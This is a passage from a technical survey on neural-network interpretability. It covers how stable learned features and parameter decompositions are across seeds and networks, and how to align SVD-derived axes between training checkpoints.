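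In GPT-2, the leading subspace of one run's unstable features also approximated the unstable features from other runs well. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case, because the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size captures about 60 percent of a vector's squared length on average. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but Gerasimov and colleagues say that it need not explain every unstable feature.

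#### Parameter decompositions

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts uvᵀ, often using more parts than the matrix's rank. They train the parts so that only a few are needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on any given input. They ran the method with different seeds on the same 67-million-parameter language model, then averaged each part's highest cosine similarity to any part from the other run.

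| What they compared | Mean highest cosine |
|---|---|
| Output vectors u | 0.48 |
| Input vectors v | 0.52 |
| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Output and input vectors before training | 0.13 |
| Whole parts before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |

A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary trained to imitate an MLP layer. The figures for whole parts look low partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their vectors, so 0.5 for each vector gives 0.25. All the trained results are well above the starting values, but the runs did not converge on one list of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition must exist, and consider faithfulness to the network's computation more important than agreement across seeds.

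#### Separating the method from the network

Running the method several times on each of several networks can separate variation between runs from variation between networks. Disagreement between runs on the same network is the baseline, and only disagreement beyond that baseline counts as a difference between networks.

Sharing a seed between runs can spoil this comparison. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, about 3 percent of features matched between seeds on the same network, but 50 to 80 percent matched between an original network and a lightly pruned copy, with one seed as the reference. The autoencoder's starting weights seem to have mattered more than the change to the network. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make autoencoders more consistent, likewise attributes the apparent stability of a competing design to shared starting weights.

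An advantage of computing a canonical form by QR and SVD is that the calculation has no random seed. Any difference between the canonical forms of two networks therefore comes from the networks themselves, apart from rounding, signs and rotations within clusters. A direct test would orthogonalise bilinear classifiers trained from several seeds, then compare their spectra, which need no matching, followed by their subspaces on the same inputs. Agreement would show that training reliably finds the same structure, but not that a person can interpret it.

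### Following a network through training

Checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare. Consecutive checkpoints are usually similar, and neurons keep their positions in the weight matrices, so they don't have to be matched. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of neurons with a counterpart in the other models rose from 4.7 percent after 100,000 steps to 5.7 percent after 300,000. More than 80 percent of these neurons still had a counterpart at the next checkpoint, and more than 90 percent did in the last two layers.

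Canonical axes can appear to jump even when the network changes smoothly. An SVD does not fix the signs of its singular vectors, so an axis may point the opposite way at the next checkpoint. Its cosine with the old axis is then close to −1, although the subspace has hardly changed.

Axes can also swap order. Suppose the diagonal of a Gram matrix moves from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1) while the off-diagonal entries stay at 0.02. The leading axis turns by 79 degrees, from about 6 to about 84 degrees from the first coordinate axis. In a plot of "axis 1", what the network represents would appear to change abruptly. But the new second axis is only 11 degrees from the old first one, so most of the jump comes from sorting the axes by eigenvalue.

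Aligning each set of axes to the previous one removes these artefacts. Run both checkpoints on the same n inputs and whiten their hidden coordinates. Let Z and Z′ hold the old and new coordinates, with one row per axis, scaled so that the rows are orthonormal. The matrix

K = Z′Zᵀ

contains the cosines between new and old axes, measured across the inputs. Changing the basis of the underlying hidden layer at either checkpoint does not affect K, provided the axes come from a gauge-invariant rule. One then

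1. matches each isolated new axis to the old axis with the largest absolute cosine,
2. flips its sign if the cosine is negative, and
3. for a cluster, takes the corresponding block of K, computes its SVD AΣBᵀ, and multiplies the new coordinates by BAᵀ.

The last step rotates the cluster's new coordinates to match the old ones as closely as possible. This cannot hide a change in the subspace, because the values in Σ are the cosines of the principal angles between the old and new subspaces, and no rotation within the cluster alters them. If these values fall well below 1, the subspace has moved. Isolated axes should not be rotated together, since that could hide a real turn. While two axes are swapping order, their eigenvalues are nearly equal, so one should treat them as a cluster until the eigenvalues separate.

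Alignment to the previous checkpoint can still miss slow change. A subspace that turns by 1 degree between checkpoints looks almost constant at each step, but may be perpendicular to its original position after 90 steps. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference reveals the drift. For networks built from products, tensor similarity avoids the problem by comparing the functions directly, without using hidden axes.
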